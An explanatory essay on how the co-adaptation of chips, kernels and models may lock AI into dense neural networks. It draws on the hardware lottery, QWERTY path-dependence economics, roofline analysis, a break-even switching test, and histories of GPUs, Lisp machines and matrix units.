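# Hardware and software co-adaptation as a barrier to switching AI paradigms

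## What co-adaptation is and how it could block a switch

Hardware and software co-adaptation is the process by which AI researchers and engineers shape models, software and chips to suit one another, until changing any one of them alone reduces performance. Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Most of the calculation in training and running such a network is dense matrix multiplication, which multiplies tables of numbers using every entry. This calculation runs on accelerators, chips that speed up one class of computation. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells and the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs. Both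 contain matrix units, circuits that only multiply matrices.

A paradigm is a broad way of building AI systems, and large neural networks are one example. Others include logic-based systems, which draw conclusions from explicit rules, and spiking networks, whose units exchange brief pulses roughly as nerve cells do. Neither competes at the frontier today. They may be worse methods, or they may be good methods held back by hardware and software that suit large neural networks. The cause matters because AI systems now write software and propose model designs. If an alternative lacks software, capable AI could supply it fairly soon, but if the chips are the obstacle, someone has to build different ones.

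### From the model down to the data centre

A researcher writes a model as a series of operators. An operator is one mathematical step, such as a matrix product or a softmax (which turns a list of scores into probabilities). She writes the model in a framework, a library such as PyTorch or JAX. The framework calls kernels, the low-level programs that carry out one or more operators on a particular chip. A network connects the chip to thousands like it in a data centre.

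People working at each level make many assumptions about the others. Model researchers assume that the operators they want exist and run fast. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), an essay from Google Research, traces this habit to the decades when general-purpose processors improved so reliably that researchers came to see hardware as "a sunk cost to work around". Framework developers assume that a limited set of operators will cover most of what researchers write. That set differs from chip to chip, which makes it hard to move a model from one chip to another.

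Programmers write kernels for a particular chip, relying on details such as the size of its on-chip memory and the shape of the blocks that its matrix unit accepts. Hooker notes that such kernels can lose much of their efficiency on other hardware. Many of the most heavily used kernels are part of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its own GPUs.

Chip designers have to assume that today's workload will still be there when the chip arrives and for some time after. According to Hooker, a new chip pays for itself only if it is used for more than three years, and she calls matrix multiplication a safe target because so many commercial neural networks depend on it. Data centre owners assume that work can be spread over thousands of chips, and they have bought memory, network links and power accordingly. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025), an essay by a researcher at Google DeepMind,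 lists memory capacity and bandwidth among the critical bottlenecks for large language models, along with the problem of dividing data and models between chips without overloading the network.

Hardware influences software as well as the other way round. Yazdanbakhsh cites the support for bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, in Google's TPUs as a case of chip and machine-learning software evolving together. He also cites FlashAttention, a way of computing attention, which is the step in which a transformer (the standard kind of language model) relates each word to the others. Its inventors built FlashAttention around the way GPUs read and write memory.

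Designing hardware and software together can bring large gains. Yazdanbakhsh credits the joint design of the TPU and TensorFlow, Google's framework, with a 30- to 80-fold gain in operations per watt on neural-network work. Such gains are not limited to matrix operations. He also reports a 500-fold speed-up over commodity hardware for Anton, a 2008 machine for scientific simulation. The two figures have different baselines and measure different things, so they are weak evidence about any particular AI method, but they suggest how much a paradigm may forgo when nobody has built a chip for it.

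The fit between hardware and models is harder to undo because hardware takes so long to develop. Yazdanbakhsh points out that hardware development takes two to three years, and the supporting software needs further time to mature, while machine-learning methods often change within weeks or months. Designers therefore have to commit to a design before they know which models the chip will run. It is sensible for them to assume that future models will resemble current ones, and the models that do then run best on the new chip.

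### The hardware lottery

This situation is usually called the hardware lottery, a term Hooker introduced. By her definition, an idea wins the lottery when it succeeds "because it is suited to the available software and hardware" and not because it is superior to the alternatives. Despite the name, the definition covers software as much as chips.

She argues that tooling has often determined which ideas won in computer science. Her examples include neural networks, which lacked suitable hardware for decades until GPUs arrived, and rule-based AI, which flourished on programming languages suited to logic. She also predicts that as chips specialise, leaving the mainstream will cost more and the gap between winning and losing ideas will grow.

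She also borrows what she calls the Anna Karenina principle, under which success requires many things to go right and a single deficiency is enough to cause failure. An unusual model can similarly run slowly even when the hardware and software support most of its operations well. If nine tenths of its operations run at full speed and the remaining tenth run 100 times slower because they lack a good kernel, the whole model takes about 11 times as long (0.9 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9).

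Hooker considers a narrow claim well supported: specialised hardware makes unconventional ideas more expensive to pursue. Her main evidence is capsule networks, an image-recognition design that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors and very badly on GPUs and TPUs. She does not claim that neural networks are the wrong path, and she says her comparisons with the brain are not meant to persuade anyone that they are. She also concedes the central difficulty, which is that it is "hard to model the counterfactual", that is, to find out whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and that there are few data points.

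An idea can be expensive to try and also bad. To show that it lost because it lacked suitable hardware, researchers need to know how it would have performed on such hardware, which usually nobody has built. They therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. They can count the operations a method needs instead of the seconds it takes, and they can try to work out how much of its slowness comes from the chip and how much from software that nobody has written.

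Yazdanbakhsh thinks that the hardware lottery can accelerate progress because it concentrates effort on methods that existing machines can handle, though he worries that it may sideline others, such as diffusion models for text. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023), a look back at the history of machine translation, argues that GPUs created the conditions for deep learning to take over that field. It adds that researchers can also influence hardware by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which helps create the market that gets those chips built. This seems right, but the customers with the most influence over the next chips are presumably those who buy the most now, and they buy them for dense networks.

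### Increasing returns and the dispute over lock-in

Economists debated this pattern before AI chips existed, mostly using typewriters as the example. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) examines why keyboards still have a layout that emerged in the 1870s from efforts to stop typebars clashing, a problem that typewriter makers solved long ago. Part of David's answer is "technical interrelatedness". A keyboard is worth more to an office if typists have memorised its layout, and David treats that memory as the system's "software". Another part is economies of scale. As more offices buy QWERTY machines, trainees have more reason to learn QWERTY, which in turn gives other offices more reason to buy it. Finally, the investment is hard to reverse because a trained typist cannot easily learn a new layout.

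In AI, kernels are written for particular chips, much as typists learn a particular keyboard layout. Additional users of a chip report faults, write libraries and add to the revenue that pays for the next generation. Retraining a large model or re-equipping a data centre is expensive, and little of the original investment can be recovered.

David writes that in the 1890s it was becoming cheaper to convert typewriters and more expensive to convert typists, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the people. In AI, kernels and the habits of the engineers who write them have so far been hard to change, as the typists were. If AI systems can rewrite kernels cheaply, software could become easier to change than chips, and the chips would then be the constraint that everyone else has to work around.

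*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) turned the argument into a model. The economic historian Douglas Puffert reproduces its numbers in his encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*. Technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, which rises by 1 for every ten earlier adoptions. Technology B starts at only 4 but gains 3 for every ten. The first adopter sees 10 against 4 and chooses A, which raises A's payoff for the next adopter, who also chooses A, and so on. Had people adopted B instead, its payoff after 30 adoptions would have been 13, the same as A's after 30, and after 90 it would have been 31, compared with 19 for A. Because everyone chooses A, nobody finds this out. An AI paradigm with good prospects but no kernels is in much the same position as B.

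In another version of Arthur's model, people's tastes differ and chance decides who arrives first. Once one technology leads by more than 20 adoptions, it offers more even to people who naturally prefer the other, so everyone chooses it from then on. Arthur concludes that the outcome need not be efficient, that no one can predict it from supply and demand, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily shift it.

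The argument depends heavily on its assumptions. An earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), explicitly assumes that adopters must choose as soon as their old equipment gives out, that their payoffs depend on past adoptions but not future ones, and that nobody can manipulate the price of either technology. Liebowitz and Margolis challenge these assumptions in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They argue that if people can foresee that B will be better, they have a reason to find a way to adopt it, and an owner of B can sell below cost at first and recover the money later.

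Liebowitz and Margolis also distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, history selects the outcome, but the outcome is no worse than the available alternatives. In the second, people come to regret the outcome, but nobody could have known better at the time. In the third, people fail to take a better option that was known and feasible. Only third-degree path dependence is a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis hold that such cases are "very difficult" to establish in theory or in fact. They treat switching costs like any other cost, so if a change would cost more than it brings, not switching is efficient, even if the alternative might look much better to someone starting from scratch.

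Liebowitz and Margolis have stronger evidence than David about the keyboard itself. David had relied on US Navy experiments in which the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. Puffert accepts that the experiments were dubious and reports ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at two to six per cent at most. He finds Liebowitz and Margolis less convincing on the history, because they never answered David's account of how QWERTY got its lead, in which typing schools and manuals taught touch typing on it first. He also argues that one can't rely on foresight when a technology is new and untested, because people lack it then. David had called his story illustrative and left open how much of the world works this way.

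For AI, this puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges lock-in. They need to identify a rival method with some demonstrated advantage and explain why nobody has exploited that advantage. Even then, it can remain unclear whether lock-in is the cause. Both believers in lock-in and sceptics can cite EPIC, a 1990s processor design that relied on the compiler rather than the chip to decide which instructions could run in parallel. Yazdanbakhsh attributes its commercial failure to immature compilers, disruption to the existing base of x86 software, and chips that did not deliver the promised performance.

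Ownership may matter more in AI than it did for typewriters. A new chip has an owner who can subsidise early users, which is the way out of lock-in that Liebowitz and Margolis describe. But a new kind of model is often first published in a paper, free for anyone to use, and then no one stands to earn back the cost of getting it started unless a large developer adopts it for its own purposes.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline model

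A useful estimate of how poorly a chip will run a method it does not suit needs only two properties of the chip and one of the program. The chip's properties are its peak rate of arithmetic, P, in operations per second, and its memory bandwidth, B, in bytes per second. The program's property is its arithmetic intensity, I, which is the number of arithmetic operations a kernel does for each byte it moves to or from memory.

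A kernel cannot calculate faster than P, and it cannot calculate faster than its data arrive. The roofline model combines the two limits:

attainable operations per second = the smaller of P and I × B

Plotted against intensity, the limit slopes upward until I = P/B and then stays flat, like the outline of a roof. Below that intensity, memory bandwidth limits a kernel's speed, and above it the arithmetic circuits do.

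Multiplying two n-by-n matrices of 16-bit numbers takes about 2n³ operations, because each of the n² entries in the result needs n multiplications and about as many additions. The two inputs and the result each hold n² numbers at two bytes a number, so the kernel moves 6n² bytes if it reads and writes everything just once. The intensity is 2n³/6n², or n/3 operations per byte, so it grows with the size of the matrices and reaches 1,000 at n = 3,000.

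Multiplying the same matrix by a single vector takes 2n² operations on about 2n² bytes (the vectors are negligible), so the intensity is about 1, however large the matrix. The chip uses each matrix entry only once after fetching it, rather than n times as in the matrix product.

Suppose a chip has its corner at 100 operations per byte, a round number chosen for illustration. Matrix products can reach the chip's peak once n passes 300. A matrix-vector product can reach at most 1 per cent of the peak, however it is programmed, because the bytes have to come from memory. For any other chip, the corner is at that chip's ratio of P to B. If designers raise P faster than B from one generation to the next, the corner moves right and methods with low intensity fall further behind the peak.

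Neural networks can have this problem too. A language model that answers one user at a time does mostly matrix-vector products, so its operators process many requests together to raise the intensity. With k vectors at once, the kernel does k times the arithmetic on nearly the same bytes, so the intensity is close to k as long as k is much smaller than n. On the chip whose corner is at 100, it takes about a hundred simultaneous requests to keep the arithmetic circuits busy. A method whose steps differ from one input to the next may not be able to combine requests this way.

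The height of the flat part of the roof also depends on which of the chip's circuits an operator uses. The matrix unit has the highest peak rate. An operator that does plenty of arithmetic per byte, but not as matrix products, has to use the chip's general circuits, which have a lower peak. If that peak were a tenth of the matrix unit's, the operator would run ten times slower than dense matrix multiplication even with perfect code.

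That factor is the hardware penalty, or how much slower a method runs than dense matrix multiplication on the same chip with the best possible software. The software penalty is how much slower the method runs than the chip allows because good kernels and compilers are missing. The roofline helps separate the two because the height of the roof reflects the hardware and the method's distance below it reflects the software.

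The separation is less clean in practice than on the graph, because intensity depends partly on the kernel. A poorly written kernel writes intermediate results out to memory and reads them back. A better one, such as FlashAttention, keeps them on the chip, which raises its intensity and moves it up the slope. Researchers can also sometimes rewrite an awkward operator as matrix products, which lets it use the matrix unit. Nobody knows what the best possible software is for a method that few people have worked on. A measured slowdown therefore gives only an upper limit on the hardware penalty, since some of it may come from programmers' inexperience with the method.

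### A break-even test

Whether a switch is worthwhile depends on these penalties, the merits of the alternative and the scale of the work. The test below combines these factors and is a simplification devised for this discussion.

Let S be what an organisation plans to spend on computing with the incumbent method to reach some result. An alternative reaches the same result with a times fewer operations, but it runs p times slower per dollar, where p is the software penalty multiplied by the hardware penalty. The alternative then costs S × p/a, and the saving is S(1 − p/a). It wins if

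a > p, and switching cost < S(1 − p/a)

The switching cost is the one-off cost of rewriting, testing, retraining and new equipment.

Even a method that needs 15 times fewer operations may not be worth switching to. With a = 15 and p = 10, the alternative costs about $667 million against a planned spend of $1 billion. It saves about $333 million, so an organisation should switch only if switching costs less than that. With a planned spend of $100 million, the saving falls to about $33 million, so the same method can be worth adopting for a very large developer but not for a small one. When a is below p, the alternative is more expensive at any scale, even before switching costs are included. With a = 8 and p = 10, for example, it costs $1.25 billion where the incumbent costs $1 billion.

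The most that an organisation could pay to switch depends a good deal on what makes up p. The table shows this maximum now and after someone has removed the software penalty entirely, with a still at 15 and S at $1 billion.

| Software penalty | Hardware penalty | Limit now | Limit with perfect software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | $333 million | $867 million |
| 2 | 5 | $333 million | $667 million |
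| 1 | 10 | $333 million | $333 million |

An outside observer couldn't tell the three cases apart, because the method runs ten times slower in each. Even the seemingly hopeless method with a = 8 would be cheap if its hardware penalty were only 2, since it would cost $250 million with perfect software.

*QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a web page, already compares the gain with the switching cost, but it discounts the gains, so that savings count for less the later they arrive. The test above omits discounting and other factors, most of which would count against a switch. Nobody knows *a* in advance, and a figure from small experiments may not hold at full scale. Organisations that already own GPUs will keep using them as long as running them costs less than the full cost of something new, which Liebowitz and Margolis consider perfectly rational. The first organisation to switch also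 pays for kernels that others may then copy. David saw the same problem among employers, who had little reason to train typists who could take the skill elsewhere.

Of these quantities, the software penalty seems the easiest for capable AI to change. Kernels and compilers are programs, and one can check a fast kernel by comparing its output with that of a slow kernel known to be correct. AI can at most reduce the penalty to 1, at which point the method runs as fast as the hardware allows. Some switching costs would also fall, because rewriting and testing software would become cheaper, but retraining would still take about as much computing time and new equipment would cost about as much as before.

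AI could also raise a by finding methods that need fewer operations. But p also slows that search, because every candidate has to train on existing chips, and those least like a dense network will be the slowest to evaluate. The hardware penalty is the hardest term to change. On a given chip, only reformulating the method to make better use of the matrix unit or the memory can reduce it. Any other reduction requires a new chip. Hooker mentions early work on using machine learning to lay out chips, but after the layout is finished, the chips still have to be manufactured and installed in a data centre.

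The incumbent would have the same help. Where dense kernels already run close to the roof, improving them further would gain little, but the roof doesn't limit how much researchers can reduce the arithmetic needed to train a neural network. If human or AI researchers halved the operations that the incumbent needs, the advantage of the alternative with a = 15 would fall to 7.5. With p still at 10, that alternative would no longer be worth adopting at any switching cost.

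## Neural networks before GPUs, and the fall of Lisp machines

Most of the ingredients of today's neural networks existed by the end of the 1980s, but neural networks became the main approach to AI only after 2012. In between, they ran on processors that suited them badly. Symbolic AI, the family of logic-based systems, was the mainstream approach from the 1960s to the mid-1980s. Several companies built computers especially for it but had almost stopped selling them by the early 1990s. Chips made for other customers strongly influenced both outcomes.

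### Training on workstations

Backpropagation calculates how much each weight in a neural network contributed to the network's error. Hooker dates its invention to 1963 and lists two reinventions, the last in 1988. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories used it to train a convolutional network to recognise handwritten digits. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Theirs had fewer than 10,000 weights and took three days to train on a Sun workstation.

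LeCun recounts in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019) that slow computers had already influenced which ideas people tried. From the 1950s to the 1980s, researchers mostly used artificial neurons that were either on or off, because multiplication was slow and a weighted sum of on-off inputs needs only additions. Backpropagation needs neurons whose output varies smoothly. Those became practical only when workstations approached a million multiply-and-add steps per second, so the lack of computing power may have delayed both the idea of backpropagation and its use.

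By the mid-1990s a typical workstation performed about 10 million arithmetic operations per second, and training a simple convolutional network could take weeks. The networks that people could train on such machines were commercially useful. LeCun estimates that his team's system was reading 10 to 20 per cent of all US bank cheques by the late 1990s. Most machine-learning researchers had nevertheless lost interest in neural networks by then, and did not return to them for over a decade.

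Hooker blames the "von Neumann bottleneck", the single channel through which data pass between a general-purpose processor (CPU) and its memory. She overstates the problem when she calls this channel badly suited to matrix multiplication, because a CPU can multiply two large matrices efficiently by holding blocks of them in its cache, a small fast memory on the chip. But researchers often trained networks on one example at a time, which produces matrix-vector products. Unless all the weights fit in the cache, these products involve little arithmetic per byte read from memory, so memory bandwidth limits their speed.

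The largest network in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, a 2005 paper by Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, was too big for the cache of their Pentium 4 processor. It took images of 28 by 28 pixels and had 1,000 units in its middle layer, which makes about 794,000 weights, or 3.2 megabytes at four bytes each. The cache held half a megabyte. Backpropagation slowed training further because it reads the table of weights in a direction that the cache handles poorly. Intel's mathematical library, which rearranges the table in small blocks, roughly doubled the training speed on the same chip, so part of the slowness came from the software.

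### Fast neural chips that nobody adopted

A Bell Laboratories group that LeCun joined spent a decade building chips for neural networks. The group's 1986 circuit computed matrix-vector products in a 12-by-12 grid of tiny resistors, but nobody could reprogram it, and the amplifiers and signal converters it needed would have cancelled the benefit of such small resistors. A later chip with 54 neurons could not take in data fast enough to use its speed.

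The group's ANNA chip, from around 1991, was much more successful technically. It ran a convolutional network with 130,000 connections in about a millisecond, about 500 times faster than the best workstations, and read zip-code digits about as accurately as they did. ANNA and a sister chip came close to commercial use on envelopes and cheques, but the engineers chose software running on ordinary signal processors instead. Within two years, FPGAs (chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure) matched ANNA's speed.

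LeCun concludes that exotic technology is hard to bring to market and that the performance of the whole system matters more than the speed of one part. If the neural network takes half the time needed to read a cheque, running it 500 times faster makes the whole job only about twice as fast. ANNA also seems to have done little to shorten training, which took weeks. It stored weights with six bits of precision, and Steinkraus and colleagues later found that even 24-bit arithmetic was too imprecise for training and doubled the error rate.

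They wrote that dedicated machine-learning hardware "most often ends up in disaster" because it is expensive, unreliable, badly documented and obsolete within a few years. It also lacked libraries, and researchers could not share results with anyone who didn't have the same machine. One of the three had seen this happen with analogue chips, FPGAs and parallel computers. Hooker adds that such chips had no consumer market to pay for repeated redesigns.

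### Borrowing chips from video games

GPUs did have a consumer market. By 2005 a high-end graphics card cost $200 to $500, and programmers could load it with pixel shaders, small programs that calculate the colour of each pixel. Steinkraus and colleagues stored a network's weights as an image and had the card compute results by rendering them. A shader could not pass information between pixels, so even adding up a row of products took several passes. Training a network with one hidden layer took about twenty different shaders.

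The best usable card trained the largest network 3.3 times faster than the basic CPU program did. Intel's library made the CPU program 2.2 times faster, so the GPU was only about 1.5 times faster than well-written CPU code. On a network with 200 middle units, the CPU with Intel's library was faster than the GPU.

In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) sped up convolutional networks by "unrolling" the convolution, which means copying each patch of the image into a large matrix so that a single matrix product applies all the filters. With a good matrix library, the unrolled version ran 2.4 to 3.0 times faster than the original program on a CPU, and 3.1 to 4.1 times faster on a GPU. Programmers could therefore get most of the early gain without a GPU by turning the network into matrix multiplication.

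The gap widened once Nvidia introduced CUDA, which let programmers use a GPU without expressing their computations as graphics operations. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained deep belief networks, a type of network that learns one layer at a time from unlabelled data. Their GPU was 12 to 72 times faster than a dual-core CPU running a highly optimised matrix library, so bad CPU code can't explain the difference. Training the largest single layer, which had 45 million weights, on a million examples took 29 minutes on the GPU and more than a day on the CPU. For convolutional networks, Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, reported a speedup of two orders of magnitude.

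Raina and colleagues used a card with 240 small cores and several times the memory bandwidth of a CPU. In exchange, it had less cache and less circuitry for handling branches in a program. The speed-up was greatest for large matrices and fell to about tenfold for a network that used many small ones. Moving data to and from the card was also slow. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took 20 milliseconds, of which the arithmetic took 0.5 per cent, so the team kept the weights on the card throughout training.

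GPUs helped some methods more than others. Steinkraus and colleagues chose neural networks after rejecting support vector machines, decision trees, nearest-neighbour search and several other popular techniques because they needed too much access to memory. This is fairly direct evidence for a hardware lottery, since a card designed for games unintentionally favoured one branch of machine learning over its competitors.

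### Sixteen thousand cores or twelve GPUs

To show how much GPUs mattered, Hooker writes that Google used 16,000 CPU cores to classify cats in 2012, and that a year later another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Her figure for Google is right. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network with a billion weights for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 cores in total, using unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. One neuron distinguished faces from other images with 81.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 64.8 per cent for always answering "no face". Other neurons responded to cats and human bodies.

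Hooker's figure for the second team is too low. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, used three servers, each with two quad-core CPUs and four GPUs, for a total of 24 CPU cores and 12 GPUs. Hooker seems to have counted one server instead of three and processors instead of cores. The correction hardly weakens her point, since 3 machines still replaced 1,000. The best face neuron in the new network reached 88.2 per cent. The two tasks were similar but not identical, because the team collected its own 10 million images and trained a larger network, with 1.8 billion weights, one layer at a time.

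GPUs also accounted for only part of the saving. Coates and colleagues linked their servers with a fast network, because copying 250 million weights over ordinary Ethernet would have taken at least eight seconds, while a GPU needed only milliseconds to process an image. Their first code reached just 300 billion operations per second on GPUs capable of more than a trillion, so they adapted the neural network to the chip, a year after Google had shown that the original design worked. They grouped the neurons into blocks in which every neuron took input from the same patch of the image, so that each block became a dense matrix product. The main kernels then ran at 702 to 885 billion operations per second on a card that reached 1,080 billion on ordinary dense matrices.

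### Data, methods and software

The breakthrough came in late 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, a student of Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, trained a large convolutional network on two gaming GPUs in five to six days. It won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and reduced the error rate from 25 to 16 per cent. LeCun notes that groups at Microsoft, Stanford and elsewhere had already run such networks on GPUs, and that computer-vision researchers had largely ignored earlier record-breaking results. Within two years of Krizhevsky's win, almost all computer-vision researchers were using convolutional networks.

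Faster chips can't be the whole explanation. LeCun also credits better methods, larger datasets and open-source libraries. The methods included a simpler function for computing neurons' outputs and dropout, a technique that reduces overfitting by randomly switching off neurons during training. ImageNet supplied 1.3 million labelled images, whereas in the 1990s large labelled datasets existed for only a few tasks, such as handwriting and speech. The libraries contained the engineering tricks that made the networks work, so other groups could repeat the results.

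These causes depended on one another. Krizhevsky's training run used about 11 GPU-days. At the speedups Raina and colleagues measured, a single dual-core CPU would have needed between four months and just over two years. This estimate is rough because the network and the GPUs were different, but it suggests that ImageNet would have been of little use to a researcher with one workstation. Nor would a GPU have helped much with only the few thousand digits available in 1989. More computing also did not guarantee better results. When Coates and colleagues enlarged their network to 11 billion weights, its best face neuron scored slightly worse, at 86.5 per cent.

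The evidence suggests that hardware was only part of what held neural networks back. They could not have taken over without something like a GPU, but for part of the 1990s they also lacked the data to make one useful.

### Computers built for Lisp

Hooker uses the term "software lotteries" for cases where programming tools gave an idea its advantage. Until the mid-1990s, AI students had to master Lisp or Prolog, the languages that had helped rule-based AI to flourish. Neural networks were awkward to write in either, and she finds no clearly suitable language for them before Matlab appeared in 1992. Lisp did not stop LeCun and Léon Bottou, however, who in 1987 began writing a neural-network simulator that users controlled through a home-made dialect of Lisp. The simulator introduced ideas that PyTorch still uses, but they had to build everything from the ground up and could not release it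 as open source until 2002, when few people were interested.

Symbolic AI had its own specialized tools, including processors. A Lisp program usually does not state in advance whether a value is a number, a list or something else, so an ordinary processor needs extra instructions to check before it can add two values. Lisp machines, which researchers at MIT developed in the 1970s, did this checking in hardware. Each word of memory had a tag, a few extra bits that recorded its data type. The Symbolics 3600, a leading model of the early 1980s, checked the tags while adding the values. If both were integers, the check added no time; otherwise, the machine switched to a slower routine. Other circuits helped with garbage collection, the automatic recovery of memory that a program no longer needs.

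All this saved a few instructions at a time, so the advantage over an ordinary processor of the same generation was probably a small factor. Such a lead doesn't last long when general-purpose chips improve quickly. If a Lisp machine starts out three times faster and rival chips double in speed every two years, it loses its lead in a little over three years unless its maker produces a new model. Sun and other workstation makers could afford new models more easily because they also sold to engineers and scientists. Compiler writers also learned to imitate the tags in software. They stored the type in the lowest bits of an ordinary word and omitted the check wherever the programmer had declared the type. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993.

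Much of the software outlived the machines. Common Lisp, a shared dialect published in 1984, made it easier to move programs to other computers. Symbolics eventually sold its operating system as a program for Digital Equipment Corporation workstations. In the mid-1980s, NASA engineers wrote CLIPS, a tool for building rule-based systems, in C, partly because Lisp was expensive and hard to get on their colleagues' computers.

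Two larger projects also failed to gain lasting adoption. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which the government launched in 1982, built parallel computers for logic programming. The computers worked, but industry did not take them up, and a follow-on project translated programs written in their language into C so that they would run on standard machines. In the United States, Thinking Machines built the Connection Machine, which had up to 65,536 very simple processors. The company went bankrupt after its funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran out.

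Hooker lists the Fifth Generation machines and the Connection Machine among those designed to favour logic programming and poorly suited to neural networks. This is a fair description of the Fifth Generation machines but a doubtful one of the Connection Machine, on which researchers were training neural networks by 1987. Her list also includes the Ring Array Processor, which a group in Berkeley built specifically to train neural networks for speech recognition. More parallel hardware for neural networks existed in those years than she implies, though most researchers had no access to it.

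Symbolic AI probably declined because of the weaknesses of expert systems, its main commercial product. The loss of Lisp machines does not explain the decline, since workstations ran the same programs faster and for less money. An expert system applies if-then rules that its developers have collected by interviewing specialists. Collecting the rules was slow, a new rule could interfere with old ones, and the system could fail badly on cases the rules did not cover. Better hardware would not have fixed these problems. Disappointed customers also stopped buying Lisp machines, so it is hard to say how many lost sales were due to competition from Sun's workstations and how many to expert systems.

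### What ended each arrangement

Lisp machines lasted roughly a decade as commercial products. They lost their place because their advantage and their market were both small, and because compilers could provide much of the same benefit on cheaper chips. The mismatch between neural networks and ordinary processors lasted about twice as long. Better matrix libraries had reduced it by 2006, but a large gap remained until researchers moved to GPUs, which the video game market had already funded.

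CPUs are unlikely to displace today's accelerators as they displaced Lisp machines. Hooker points out that CPUs no longer improve at the old pace, now that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, has stopped delivering automatic gains. GPUs also have the large market now, as Sun's workstations did in the 1980s. A paradigm that needs its own chip would be in the position Symbolics was in. Its prospects would be better if it ran tolerably on GPUs, or on some other chip that people already buy in large numbers for a different purpose.

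## Capsule networks and the matrix units in GPUs and TPUs

Matrix units supply most of a modern accelerator's arithmetic capacity, so how well an unusual method runs depends largely on how much of its work they can do. Capsule networks, Hooker's main example of an idea held back by this dependence, need several kinds of arithmetic besides matrix multiplication. The example is weaker than it looks, because capsule networks also failed in ways that a different chip would probably not have prevented.

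### How a matrix unit works

The matrix unit of a TPU is a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that each multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Each cell first loads one weight and keeps it. The inputs enter at the left edge and move one cell to the right each clock cycle, while the running totals move down.

A two-by-two array is enough to show the sequence. Suppose the top row holds the weights 1 and 2, the bottom row holds 3 and 4, and the inputs are 5 for the top row and 6 for the bottom row.

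- Cycle 1: the top-left cell multiplies 5 by 1, sends the total of 5 down and passes the input to the cell on its right.
- Cycle 2: the top-right cell multiplies 5 by 2 and sends 10 down. The 6 enters the bottom-left cell, which multiplies it by 3, adds the 5 from above and puts out 23.
- Cycle 3: the bottom-right cell multiplies 6 by 4, adds the 10 from above and puts out 34.

The pair (23, 34) is the product of the input vector and the matrix. Another vector can enter one cycle after the first, so a long queue of vectors keeps all four cells busy nearly all the time.

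A 128-by-128 array can do 16,384 multiply-adds per cycle while taking in only 128 new inputs, because it uses each input in 128 multiplications and reuses each weight for every vector in the queue. *TPUs vs GPUs for Transformers BERT* (2018) explains that the chip can start copying the next 128-by-128 block while it waits for the previous one, which helps avoid long waits. But the array needs large matrices to keep its cells busy. An 8-by-8 matrix occupies 64 of the 16,384 cells and leaves 99.6 per cent idle.

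Nvidia's Tensor Cores achieve similar reuse through very large instructions. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and their web article on the paper gives the block sizes. The largest instruction that runs on a single core multiplies a 128-by-16 block by a 16-by-256 block and adds the result to a table of running totals. It does 524,288 multiply-adds on 6,144 input numbers, or about 85 for each number read. With an ordinary instruction on the same chip, 32 threads do one multiply-add each, and every thread has to read three numbers to do it.

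The matrix unit saves energy by spreading each instruction and each memory fetch over many multiplications. For simple arithmetic, fetching and decoding an instruction and moving numbers to the circuits that use them can use more energy than the multiplication itself. Reading a number from off-chip memory takes hundreds of times as much energy as multiplying it. In return, the programmer has to use fixed block shapes and cannot make any step depend on the result of the one before.

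### The matrix unit's share of the chip

Vendors' data sheets give separate ratings for the matrix unit and the general circuits. In the table, the figures for Rubin, Nvidia's newest data-centre GPU, come from Nvidia's specifications, and the other rows come from the older chips' data sheets. All speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Number format in the matrix unit | Matrix unit | Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | Ratio |
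|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 (2017) | 16-bit | 125 | 15.7 | 8 |
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 16-bit | 312 | 19.5 | 16 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 16-bit | 989 | 67 | 15 |
| AMD MI300X (2023) | 16-bit | 1,307 | 163 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 16-bit | 4,000 | 130 | 31 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 8-bit | 17,500 | 130 | 135 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 4-bit, training | 35,000 | 130 | 269 |

The ratio is a first estimate of the hardware penalty for a method that cannot use the matrix unit. On Rubin it is about 31 if dense networks use 16-bit numbers, and much higher if they can use 4-bit numbers and the alternative can't. A method that works with 16-bit numbers can narrow the gap, because the general circuits of recent Nvidia chips can process two such numbers with one instruction.

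The estimate can also be too low. Rubin's memory delivers 19.2 trillion bytes per second, so a kernel needs about 7 operations per byte to keep even the general circuits busy, and about 208 to keep the matrix unit busy in 16-bit arithmetic. Memory bandwidth limits a method that does only one operation per byte to 1/208 the speed of dense matrix multiplication, whichever circuits it uses.

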